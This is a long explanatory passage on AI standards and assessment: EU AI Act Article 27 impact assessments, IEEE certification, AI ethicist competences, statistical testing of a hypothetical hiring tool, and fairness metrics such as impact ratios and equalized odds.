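*Impact Matters!* (2026), which proposes an audit method for sustainability and the public interest, draws on ISO/IEC 42005, UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment and the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. An organisation may have to complete several such questionnaires, as well as assessments of privacy, security and environmental effects. An annex to ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to coordinate them.

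### The fundamental rights assessment in EU law

Article 27 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a similar assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. In the assessment, deployers must describe how and for how long they will use the system, whom it may affect, how it could harm those people, and how humans will oversee it. They must also describe what they will do if the harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints.

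The Act classifies tools that rank job applicants as high-risk, but most private employers do not have to assess the tools' effect on fundamental rights before using them. A public hospital hiring nurses with such a tool would have to do this assessment, while a private logistics company hiring drivers with the same tool would not, even though rejection may harm a driver as much as a nurse.

| | ISO/IEC 42005 | Article 27 |
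|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary guidance | Legal duty |
| Who does it | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Certain deployers of high-risk systems |
| When | The organisation decides, over the system's whole life | Before first use, with updates when the information is out of date |
| What it covers | Benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society | Risks to fundamental rights |
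| Consultation | Recommended | Not required by the article |
| Who else sees it | The organisation decides | The deployer reports the results to a market surveillance authority |

The law fixes the rights that an Article 27 assessment has to consider, so a hospital cannot leave out non-discrimination just because its stakeholders care more about speed. ISO/IEC 42005 covers more kinds of effect, including benefits, but leaves more for the organisation to decide. Neither sets a level of risk at which the organisation has to stop.

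Many deployers will already have done a data protection impact assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces wording under which the fundamental rights assessment complements the data protection assessment where the two overlap. *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems* has different wording, which lets the deployer refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in. That would save work, but a data protection assessment may contain little about whether a ranking is discriminatory, so a deployer that mostly copies could miss the main problem.

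The Act requires the EU's AI Office to provide a template questionnaire with an automated tool. *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025) points out that the Act does not explain what the tool should automate, and proposes a machine-readable vocabulary for the information in these assessments. Software could alert the hospital that it has left out a group of applicants, but could not decide whether the risk to that group is acceptable.

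*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns against turning the assessment into a one-off compliance document. It recommends tracking errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints during use, and updating the assessment after any material change in the model, provider or context. The hospital would need the vendor's cooperation, since it may not notice an update until the rankings look different.

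### Fixed criteria: IEEE CertifAIEd

IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme with criteria in four areas: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These areas are the same for every applicant, whereas a team using IEEE 7000 identifies the values that matter in one particular setting.

An assessor checking the ranking tool for transparency might look for evidence that applicants know it ranked them. For accountability, the assessor would ask who is responsible for a wrong ranking. Evidence on algorithmic bias could include selection rates for different groups, and evidence on privacy could include the rules on how long the vendor keeps applications. Some of this evidence, such as selection rates, is measurable, but whether a notice to applicants is clear enough is a matter of judgement, and two assessors could score it differently.

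An employer that sees a certificate of this kind should ask for the result in each area and the rule that combines them. If a scheme averaged the four areas, a tool that scored 90 out of 100 in three of them and 30 for bias would score 75 overall. If the scheme required at least 60 in every area, the same tool would fail. Fixed areas make products easier to compare, but they can miss what matters most in a particular case. The applicants in the earlier example wanted a prompt reply, which does not fit well into any of the four areas.

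### Guidance still in progress

Several other documents advise on ethics without setting requirements for a system. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, shows that most were unfinished in July 2026.

| Document | Subject | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24368 | Overview of ethical and societal concerns | Published in 2022 |
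| ISO/IEC 22443 | Guidance on addressing those concerns | In development |
| CEN-CENELEC technical specification | Tools for handling ethical issues over a system's life | In development |
| CEN-CENELEC technical specification | Training organisations in AI ethics and social concerns | In development |
| CEN-CENELEC technical report | Impact assessment and EU fundamental rights | In development |

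ISO/IEC's *Overview of ethical and societal concerns* (2022), the technical report at the top of the table, covers themes such as fairness, human control of technology and labour practices. It also describes practices such as ethics reviews and lists of prohibited applications. A vendor could use it to check its own policy for obvious gaps.

*AI ethics in European standardisation* (Tartaro, 2024) lists the European documents on tools and training, and one on the competence of AI ethicists, separately from the standards that the European Commission requested to support the AI Act. These documents are therefore unlikely to carry the legal weight of harmonised standards. However, ethics also appears in the requested standards. Tartaro notes that the one on AI risk management has to cover risks to fundamental rights and EU values.

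### Assessing the ethicist

EN 18274:2026, which sets requirements for AI ethicists, is finished. BSI's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026) describes the standard's scope as the knowledge, skills and attitudes the role needs, including a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights. DIN, the German standards body, lists a German edition dated October 2026.

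CEN's draft (2025) describes AI ethicists primarily as advisers and not as judges of what is ethically correct. They identify problems, lead discussions and help others to reason, while the organisation's leaders and relevant stakeholders make the final decision. The draft prohibits an organisation from leaving moral deliberation to its ethicists alone and requires an internal committee for it. Ethicists must have a contract that protects their independence, and they must keep company information confidential. They should also help to protect whistle-blowers, which could conflict with their duty of confidentiality if a whistle-blower reveals the same information.

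The draft sets out 11 competences. Five concern governance, such as managing stakeholders and distinguishing ethical concerns from legal ones. The other six concern the system's life cycle, including impact assessment, ethics-based auditing and ethical reasoning. Candidates show their knowledge through qualifications and experience, and their skills by being able to carry out the tasks.

CEN intended the document as a basis for certifying ethicists, but the draft specifies no levels of proficiency, so a certification body would have to decide how good at ethical reasoning a candidate needs to be. It could test whether candidates can explain duty ethics or run a difficult meeting between recruiters and applicants. Testing whether they give good moral advice is much harder, because examiners may disagree about what good advice is.

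A certified ethicist would probably improve the vendor's impact assessment. But the certificate doesn't show whether the vendor followed the ethicist's advice, and the draft leaves the ethicist's responsibilities entirely up to the organisation. An employer would learn more from the minutes of a meeting where the ethicist objected than from the certificate.

### Could an unethical system pass?

A vendor could follow IEEE 7000 and still build a tool that most people would call unethical. For example, the tool might rank job applicants by how unlikely they are to join a union or complain about low pay. The vendor could consult employers, recruiters and a few satisfied recent hires, and record efficiency, loyalty and harmony as its core values. If it then ranked these values, wrote measurable requirements for each and kept a complete Value Register, an auditor could trace every feature of the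 tool back to a value.

The standard's ranking criteria would give a conscientious team reason to stop. A tool that screens out people who might stand up for themselves arguably uses them merely as a means to an end, and it is hard to see how it is good for society. But the vendor's own executives and the representatives they invited are the ones who apply the criteria. If they record that they considered the criteria and found no problem, an auditor who checks only the process has little ground for a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 42005, too, the vendor could describe the harm accurately and then approve the tool.

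The argument for standardising only the process is that people disagree about values, often for good reasons. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of two voice assistants in 2017. When a user told Amazon's Alexa in the United States "I am so sad", it said it wished it had arms to cuddle the user. The Russian company Yandex's assistant replied that no one had said life was a fun event. The replies favour different values, comfort and toughness, and a standards committee has no special authority to choose between them for every country. People also disagree about hiring, such as how much weight an employer should give to hardship in an applicant's past. A standard can require the company to hear the people affected, give reasons and name someone who is responsible, all of which an auditor can check without taking a side.

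This argument works well when reasonable people disagree, as they do about the voice assistants. It is much weaker for the anti-union tool, whose main problem is that the people it harms had no say. Habermas's test requires everyone affected to take part freely and as equals. In practice, the company picks the participants, sets the agenda and makes the final decision, and job applicants may never learn that a discussion took place. An audit can show that the company followed each step without showing that the process was fair to the applicants.

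Two additions would make it harder for such a tool to pass. The first is a minimum requirement that no ranking of values can override. Fundamental rights serve as that minimum in an Article 27 assessment, though only for the deployers it covers. IEEE 7000 has a weaker version, since teams consider existing laws and guidelines when they rank values. However, the ISO/IEC/IEEE text includes a notice that complying with the standard does not amount to complying with regulations. The second addition is outside scrutiny. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that regulators, worker representatives and affected communities need enough information to test whether safeguards work. A trade union that saw the vendor's Value Register, for example, would object to it.

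Spiekermann and Winkler claim that their method, value-based engineering, can establish that a system is "ethical" in the sense of serving the good, unlike lists of principles for avoiding harm. The anti-union tool counts against this claim, because ruling it out requires judging the vendor's values as well as how the vendor arrived at them. A vendor that has followed IEEE 7000 can truthfully say whom it consulted, which values it chose and why, and how it built them into the product. If it publishes that record, applicants and their representatives can dispute the choices.

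## How does testing an AI system differ from testing other software?

With ordinary software, a tester can usually work out the right answer in advance. For example, if a payroll program has to pay time and a half for every hour above 40 in a week, someone who works 44 hours at £20 an hour should get £920. If the program shows any other amount, it has a fault, and a programmer can look for the line of code responsible. A program that gives the right answer today will also give it for the same hours and rate next month.

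For the ranking tool, each of these steps is harder.

### Why ordinary tests fall short

The vendor used machine learning because nobody could write down a rule for who belongs at the top of the list, so the tester has no full specification to test against. ISO/IEC 25059, which defines quality characteristics for AI systems, changes the usual definition of correctness to allow for this. arc42's summary of the standard, *ISO/IEC 25059*, quotes the reason, which is that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". One bad ranking does not show that the tool is faulty, as one wrong payslip would for the payroll program, so the tester has to measure how often the tool goes wrong.

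That requires knowing when a ranking is wrong. Testers call a source of correct outputs an oracle. The payroll rule is an oracle, but no such rule determines whether a nurse with ten years on one ward should rank above one with four years on three wards. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a technical report on testing AI-based systems, discusses this as the test oracle problem. The employer could wait to see who does well in the job, but would learn only about the people it hired.

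Testers often fall back on labelled data, such as managers' ratings of past recruits. TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing, calls such a label the "ground truth" but notes that it may not match the real world (ISO/IEC, 2025). If managers rated part-time nurses too harshly, a tool that makes the same mistake will do well in the test.

The tool's behaviour comes from data as well as code. Every line of code can be correct while the tool ignores a nursing qualification because the training records list it under an old name. The vendor can retrain the tool on better records, but this may change scores that were fine before, so after each update the tester has to repeat tests that the previous version passed.

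An AI system can also produce different outputs from the same input, which ISO/IEC give as one reason for having a separate quality standard for AI. The language model in the ranking tool may summarise an application accurately on Monday, then leave out the applicant's last job when it summarises the same application on Tuesday. A tester has to run such a case many times and report how often it fails.

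Finally, a system's performance can drift after release. TS 42119-2, like the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001, links drift to changes in the incoming data. Many researchers use the term "concept drift" more narrowly, to mean a change in the right answer. If hospitals began to need nurses who could use a new records system, a job application that deserved a high score last year might no longer deserve one, and old test data would not reveal the change.

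A machine learning system often has all of these problems together, while other software can have some of them. A program that simulates the climate, for example, also has no certain oracle.

### Choosing tests by risk

TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, keeps most of ordinary software testing. It applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing to AI and adds tests for data and models. Firms "shall" follow the series' test processes and documentation rules, so an assessor can check whether they do.

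Nobody can try every possible application, so the tester has to choose, and TS 42119-2 makes risk the main basis for choosing. The firm lists what could go wrong in its data, models, inputs, outputs and development process. It then ranks these risks by likelihood and severity, as in the risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001. The vendor might score both from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

| Risk | Likelihood × severity | Test |
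|---|---|---|
| The training records contain few nurses | 4 × 4 = 16 | Check how well the data represent the intended use |
| The tool misreads who holds a nursing licence | 3 × 5 = 15 | Measure the model's error rate |
| The upload page drops the second page of an application | 2 × 5 = 10 | Check that the components work together |
| Scores get worse after release | 3 × 3 = 9 | Repeat the model tests on recent applications |

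Testing cannot deal with every risk. ISO/IEC give the example of a shortage of trained program designers. A firm is sometimes better off accepting a risk, transferring it or preparing a contingency plan. Treating one risk can also increase another. For example, if the vendor adds nursing records from a single hospital, the tool may learn that hospital's practices.

### Testing the data and the model

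Software testers work through a sequence of levels, from small parts of a program to the whole system. TS 42119-2 adds two levels for AI, data quality testing and model testing. For the ranking tool, the usual order would be:

1. **Unit testing.** A programmer checks that a small piece of code reads "3 May 2019" as the right date.
2. **Data quality testing.** The vendor examines the hiring records it uses to build the model.
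3. **Model testing.** The vendor runs the trained model on applications it has not seen.
4. **Integration testing.** A tester checks that the upload page passes complete applications to the model.
5. **System testing.** The tester tries the whole tool, including its speed and security.
6. **Acceptance testing.** The employer's recruiters try it on their own vacancies.

The tool contains two models, one for scores and one for summaries, so the vendor has to carry out levels 2 and 3 for each.

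Some data tests are static, which means the tester examines the data without running anything. Suppose nursing applications make up 2% of the training records but 60% of what the employer receives. The records could be accurate and complete but still not represent this employer's applications. The tester should also check the labels. If two experienced people review 300 records and find 24 wrong labels, the label error rate is 8%. A measured error rate below 5% for the tool would then be hard to interpret, because the tool may have learned the same mistakes.

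The vendor also has to train the model on one set of data, compare candidate versions on a separate validation set and measure the chosen version on a separate test set. If it used the same data to choose and to measure, the chosen version would look better than it is, partly because it happened to suit those applications. Information can also leak between sets in less obvious ways. A nurse who applied in January and again in March may appear in both the training data and the test data, so the model would be tested on someone it had already been trained on.

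Model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended use. It covers both correctness and bias, which needs separate measures. ISO/IEC consider it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically once the system is in use. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has a separate specification on continuous assessment, TS 104 008. Two further parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series cover red teaming and systems that generate text from prompts.

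### Testing without the right answer

Metamorphic testing avoids part of the oracle problem. The tester needs to know only how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, not the correct output for either one.

For the ranking tool, the tester could take 1,000 real applications and make a copy of each with two neighbouring letters swapped, as in an ordinary typing error. The tester decides beforehand that the swap should not change a score by more than two points out of 100, but does not need to decide what any score should be. The tool then scores all 2,000 documents. If the scores differ by more than two points in 80 pairs, the tool fails the test in 8% of cases.

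ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025), gives similar examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. A tester can add a random web address to a social media post and check that the output stays the same. A tester can also check that a change does not move the output in the wrong direction. For example, adding a positive phrase to a text should not make a program that detects positive feeling much less confident that the text is positive. Similarly, adding a qualification that the job requires should not lower an applicant's score.

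Choosing what to compare still takes judgement, because a typing error should not affect a nurse's score but might reasonably affect a proofreader's. Metamorphic tests can find faults, but they cannot show that a ranking is good. A tool that gave every applicant 50 points would pass both the typing test and the qualification test.

Software testers can now get a certificate that covers these methods. The *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (April 2026) from ISTQB, an international board for tester qualifications, includes metamorphic testing and back-to-back testing, which compares two versions of a system on the same inputs. If the vendor's new version moves 30 of 1,000 applicants by more than ten places, a recruiter can look at those 30 first. The comparison will not reveal mistakes that both versions make.

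### How much have the tests covered?

A tester also needs a way to know when to stop adding cases. In equivalence partitioning, an ordinary software testing technique that TS 42119-2 also applies to AI, the tester divides inputs into groups the system should handle alike and tries at least one case from each. For example, four types of job, three languages and two file formats make 24 groups. If the tests include cases from 18 of them, coverage is 75%, and the tester knows which six groups are missing.

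Testers of ordinary software also measure how much of the code their tests have run. This tells them little about a neural network, which consists of many simple units called neurons. Almost every input runs the same code, so a handful of applications could reach 100% coverage. Specialist measures look inside the network instead, and a question in ASTQB's *ISTQB AI Testing v2.0 Sample Exam Answers* (2026) asks about one that counts neurons. The simplest measure of this kind is neuron coverage:

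neuron coverage = neurons that become active in at least one test / all neurons

A neuron counts as active if its output rises above a level the tester sets. If the scoring model has 10,000 neurons and 50 test applications activate 7,000 of them, coverage is 70%. The tester could add unusual applications until coverage reached 95%.

The known weakness of neuron coverage is that a neuron can be active while the network gives a wrong answer. A tester can reach 95% coverage without checking a single score. Tests that activate each neuron separately may also miss faults that come from a particular combination of neurons. Pages of nonsense might raise coverage, and lowering the level at which a neuron counts as active would raise it without any new tests. Low coverage can therefore suggest where to look for new test cases, but high coverage is poor evidence that a system works.

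### Is 3% below 5%?

Before the tool scores an application for a nursing post, it works out from the text whether the applicant holds a current licence. This question has a right answer, which the employer can look up in the official register. The employer requires an error rate below 5%.

A tester runs 200 past applications through the tool and finds six errors, or 3%. This looks like a pass, but 200 other applications might have produced nine errors, or two. A tool with a true error rate of exactly 5% would make six errors or fewer in about 12% of such tests. The tester therefore calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. For k errors in n cases, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate p that solves:

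Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is p. If p were at the upper bound, a result this good would happen one time in 20.

| Cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Does the test show a rate below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 3% | 5.83% | No |
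| 400 | 12 | 3% | 4.82% | Yes |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.52% | Yes |
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 4.95% | Yes |

The error rate was the same in the first two tests, but only the larger test meets the requirement. The smaller one does not show whether the tool is good or bad, so the employer should ask for more cases.

Good tools can also fail small tests. A test of 400 cases allows at most 12 errors, and a tool with a true error rate of 3% would exceed that about four times in ten. A vendor with a good product therefore has its own reason to pay for a larger test.

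All these figures assume that the test cases are independent, random picks from the kind of applications the tool will receive, with correct labels. If the vendor took all 400 from large hospitals, the bound of 4.82% would not apply to care homes. If 100 of them came from one recruitment agency that uses the same form for everyone, the tool might get all 100 wrong for the same reason, or all 100 right, and the test would provide less information than 400 independent cases would.

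The tester also has to fix the number of cases in advance. A vendor that kept adding applications until the bound fell below 5% would give itself many chances to pass by luck. Testing many versions and reporting the best one creates a similar problem. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), a specification on measuring classification performance, includes the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. This correction divides the accepted chance of a false result by the number of comparisons, so a vendor that tested ten versions would replace 0.05 with 0.005.

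### When the error rate is the wrong measure

Suppose 388 of the 400 applicants in the larger test hold a licence and 12 do not. A broken tool that answers "yes" for everybody makes 12 errors, so it meets the employer's requirement.

TS 4213 warns that accuracy alone can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. It defines several other measures in terms of true and false positives and negatives. Here the broken tool has 388 true positives, 12 false positives and no negatives of either kind:

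| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers / all cases | 388/400 = 97% |
| Precision | Correct "yes" answers / all "yes" answers | 388/400 = 97% |
| Recall | Correct "yes" answers / all licensed applicants | 388/388 = 100% |
| F1 | Combination of precision and recall | 98.5% |
| Specificity | Correct "no" answers / all unlicensed applicants | 0/12 = 0% |

Four of the five results look excellent. Only the specificity shows that the tool never notices a missing licence, which is the mistake a hospital most needs to avoid. The employer should have set a separate error limit for unlicensed applicants. To show that the error rate for them is below 5%, the tester would need at least 59 such applicants and no errors. If 3% of applicants are unlicensed, the tester would have to collect about 2,000 applications or search specifically for unlicensed applicants.

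TS 4213 covers only classification (sorting things into classes such as licensed and unlicensed), not ranking. ISO/IEC are preparing a full standard to replace the specification, which will also cover regression, clustering and recommendation. They registered the draft in May 2026.

### Testing under worse conditions

The licence check might work well on clean text and fail on a poor scan. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. It distinguishes unusual conditions within the system's intended use from conditions outside it. For a program that recognises German spoken in Germany, background noise is an unusual condition within the intended use. Austrian German is outside that use, but a buyer may still want to know how well the program recognises it.

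Testers can assess robustness by comparing performance under normal and difficult conditions. If the tool misreads 3% of licences in clean documents and 9% in scans, its accuracy drops by six percentage points. Testers can also change individual inputs, as in metamorphic testing, and count the failures. They should test each kind of disturbance separately where possible and then in realistic combinations, since a poor scan of an application with typing errors may cause more trouble than either problem alone.

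The firm also has to repeat the assessment during use, with recent data and the same thresholds, and more often where the risk is higher. Voting on the draft has closed, but it is not yet a published standard.

### Proof instead of samples

Testers who check 400 applications can draw conclusions about the rest only by statistical inference. Formal methods can prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers their use on neural networks. An attempt to prove a property can produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

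One method, abstract interpretation, follows ranges of values through the network. Suppose a neuron computes 3x − 2y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.2. The smallest possible output is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the largest is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6. A program can pass this range to the next layer and continue until it has a range for the final score. If that whole range lies above 50 points, every input within the limits will score above 50, including inputs that were never tested.

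The method can be too cautious. Suppose one neuron outputs x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and another outputs −x. Their sum is always zero, but a program that looks only at the ranges adds the two and gets a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The draft of TS 42119-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) calls such methods sound but potentially incomplete, which means that anything they prove is true, but they may fail to prove some true statements. More exact methods exist, but the computation they need can grow very fast with the size of the network.

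For the ranking tool, the greater difficulty is stating a useful property to prove. The vendor might prove that the score never falls when years of experience increase and all other inputs stay the same. But the vendor has no mathematical definition of "the best nurse comes first", and even "two texts that describe the same career" is hard to define.

The draft of TS 42119-3 combines formal methods with simulation and evaluation. Simulation is most useful for systems such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, where a mistake in a real trial could injure someone. Evaluation includes checks of calibration, which compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. When the tool reports 90% confidence that an applicant holds a licence, it should be right about 90% of the time. ISO/IEC intend these methods to complement testing, not replace it.

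ISO sent the draft of this document back to the committee in October 2025, after a vote, and registered a second draft for approval in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

### Should a standard set the pass mark?

The employer's limit of 5% did not come from any of these documents. Like ISO/IEC 42001, they leave the firm to decide what result is good enough:

| Document | What it provides | What the firm decides |
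|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Test processes and ways to choose tests by risk | What performance is acceptable |
| TS 4213 | Definitions of measures and ways to compare results | Which measure to use and what value is enough |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Methods for assessing robustness | How large a drop or failure rate to allow |
| TS 42119-3 (draft) | Methods for proof, simulation and evaluation | Which properties the system should have |
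| ISO/IEC 25059 | A list of quality characteristics | Which ones matter and what target to set |

A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is in preparation. The enquiry on *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), CEN's draft for adopting it in Europe, closed in March 2026. The new edition is also a quality model, so it will help firms describe what they want from a system, but they will still have to set the numerical targets themselves.

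The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires a firm to set each threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing, taking account of the task, the context and good practice. This makes it harder to loosen a threshold after a disappointing result. But the draft also lets a firm that set no threshold at the start set one during development, in light of a first performance measurement. A vendor could find that its tool misreads 7% of licences and then set a limit of 8%. The employer should therefore ask when the vendor set the threshold and what it knew about the tool's performance at the time.

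An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 has to cover a wide range of uses, which is one reason not to set a single error limit in it. Some errors are also more serious than others. If a tool checks nurses' licences, wrongly passing an unlicensed nurse is worse than asking a licensed one for proof. An error rate also means little without the test data. The same tool might misread 3% of licences in typed documents and 9% in scans, so a vendor could meet a fixed limit by testing on easier documents. And because a committee can take years to agree on a limit, current systems may already beat it easily when it is published.

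On the other hand, the vendor has an interest in a low pass mark, and many buyers do not know enough to challenge it. Buyers also cannot compare products if every vendor chooses its own measure and limit. A fixed minimum would protect applicants even if the buyer did not care.

The objections to a single limit for all AI systems are strong, but they are weaker for a limit that covers one narrow use. A health regulator could require any tool that checks nursing licences to miss fewer than 1% of unlicensed applicants, and test every tool on the same confidential set of documents. The limit would then mean the same thing for every vendor, though someone would have to pay for the test set and renew it as documents changed.

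If no such limit exists, the employer can write one into the contract, along with the measure to be used, the number of test cases and where they must come from. For an employer that receives 4,000 nursing applications a year, a 5% error rate means 200 mistakes, and the employer knows better than the vendor whether its recruiters could catch them.

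## How is bias measured, and what can the numbers not decide?

A tester can find out whether the ranking tool treats men and women differently by counting its results separately for each group. Whether a difference is acceptable is an ethical question, so work on bias needs evidence from both testing and ethical assessment.

### Bias and unfairness

ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) covers bias at every stage of a system's life. It defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. The definition is neutral because a machine learning system must treat different inputs differently to be useful. The ranking tool, for example, should put licensed nurses above unlicensed ones. Bias is "unwanted" when it is not part of what the system is meant to do.

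Fairness concerns the effects on people. TR 24027 does not define it, because views of what is fair vary with culture, generation and political opinion. A hiring policy that favours people with relevant qualifications is biased but can be fair. A policy of rejecting every candidate has no bias, but qualified candidates would think it unfair.

Comparing interview rates does not reveal every kind of unfairness. Suppose the tool's language model leaves more jobs out of its summaries when applicants write in their second language. The tool serves these applicants worse, even if recruiters interview them at the same rate as everyone else.

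### Measuring one set of results

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews the people the tool selects. Experienced recruiters then read all 400 applications and judge who was qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified | 100 | 70 |
| Selected | 60 | 42 |
| Selected and qualified | 60 | 42 |

The simplest measure is the selection rate:

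selection rate = people selected / people who applied

It is 60/200, or 30%, for men and 42/200, or 21%, for women. The impact ratio compares the two:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

The impact ratio for women is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still matter, and a larger one may mean little if few people applied. New York City's bias audit law also uses impact ratios.

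The true positive rate, which is the same as recall, covers only qualified applicants:

true positive rate = qualified people selected / all qualified people

The true positive rate is 60/100 for men and 42/70 for women, or 60% for both. TR 24027 calls this equality of opportunity. By this measure the tool treats men and women equally, although it fails the four-fifths rule.

Calibration concerns the scores behind the selection. If a score is meant to be the probability that an applicant is qualified, the tool is calibrated when, for every group and every score s:

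P(qualified | score = s, group) = s

If only half of the women with a score of 0.7 were qualified, recruiters who relied on the score would overrate them. The table has no scores, so it cannot show whether the tool is calibrated.

Testers also need the false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people the tool selects:

false positive rate = unqualified people selected / all unqualified people

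Here the false positive rate is zero for both groups. TR 24027 uses the term "equalized odds" when groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, so this tool meets that condition too.

A gap can look larger or smaller depending on whether a tester compares rejection rates or acceptance rates. The tool rejects 70% of men and 79% of women, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.89. For the same 400 people, the acceptance rates are 30% for men and 21% for women, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 0.70, which sounds much worse.

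### Why the measures conflict

The vendor might hope to fix the tool so that it does well on every measure. Simple arithmetic shows why this is usually impossible. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

selection rate = q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate

When two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), the gap between their selection rates is:

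(q for men − q for women) × (TPR − FPR) = (0.50 − 0.35) × (0.60 − 0) = 0.09

This is the gap between 30% and 21%. It disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would.

The vendor can equalise the selection rates by giving up equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates. If the employer has only 102 interviews to offer, it could interview 51 qualified men and 51 qualified women. A qualified man would then have a 51% chance of an interview and a qualified woman a 73% chance. Or the employer could add 18 unqualified women to the original list. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 60%, but the false positive rate would be 14% for women and zero for men.

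There is a further conflict when the tool makes mistakes about whom to select. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this relation, in which precision is the share of selected people who are qualified:

FPR = q / (1 − q) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

Suppose the tool's precision is 75% and its true positive rate is 60% for both groups. It selects 80 men, 20 of them unqualified, and 56 women, 14 of them unqualified. The false positive rate is 20% for men (20 of 100 unqualified men) and 11% for women (14 of 130 unqualified women), so an unqualified man is almost twice as likely to get an interview as an unqualified woman. When the share of qualified people differs between groups, a tool that selects any qualified people can have equal rates on all three measures only if it selects no unqualified people. The tool in the original example selected only qualified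 people.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score of qualified people is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of unqualified people. All three can hold only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the tool predicts perfectly. All three can hold approximately only if the shares are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

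These results still allow a vendor to meet any one of the conditions. But better engineering cannot remove the conflict between them unless it makes the tool nearly perfect, which is unlikely when the tool predicts job performance.

The choice of measure can change an audit's verdict, as a dispute over the criminal justice tool COMPAS shows. American courts used COMPAS to predict reoffending, and in *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined its ratings of defendants in one Florida county. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, since roughly six in ten people who received one in each group did reoffend. Both findings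 could be true because the two sides used different measures and the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

### Choosing which measure should count

Each measure corresponds to a different complaint:

| Complaint | Measure |
|---|---|
| Women get fewer interviews than men. | Impact ratio |
| Qualified women have a worse chance than qualified men. | True positive rate |
| The same score means different things for men and women. | Calibration |
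| Unqualified men get interviews more easily than unqualified women. | False positive rate |

A larger test would measure each of these more precisely, but it would not show which complaint is most serious. That depends on moral questions, such as whether an employer should make up for disadvantages people faced earlier in life, and whether wrongly rejecting a good applicant is worse than interviewing a poor one.

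The case for equal true positive rates is that an employer needs people who can do the job. If fewer women have the necessary training, the employer may not be responsible for that. The employer would still score badly on the impact ratio, and could improve its score by interviewing women who have no chance of getting the job.

The impact ratio has the advantage that it does not depend on anyone's judgement of who is qualified. Suppose the recruiters who judged the 400 applications had wrongly ruled out 30 women because they disqualified anyone with a career break of more than a year. Then 100 women were qualified, not 70, and the true positive rate for women is 42/100, or 42%. The tool now fails on true positive rate, which it passed before, although the tool and its selections are the same.

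This problem is common, because managers' ratings and other labels can carry past bias. In the COMPAS case, "reoffending" meant a new arrest, which depends partly on where the police look. ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), requires organisations, where appropriate, to consider how labels that stand in for something unobservable can have unintended effects.

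In the hiring example, the employer should therefore look at both results. Equal true positive rates are reassuring only if the judgement of who is qualified is sound, and an impact ratio of 0.70 is a good reason to check that judgement. If the recruiters' criteria are necessary for the job, the employer has a much better defence of the gap. It still has to decide whether to try to narrow the gap, for example by advertising more widely or offering training.

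### Which groups to compare

TS 12791 uses the term "at-risk group" for people whom unwanted bias could harm. The organisation has to identify these groups, including groups that appear only when two characteristics intersect. Suppose the tool selects people from four groups of 100 applicants:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 | 40 | 60 of 200 |
| Women | 40 | 20 | 60 of 200 |
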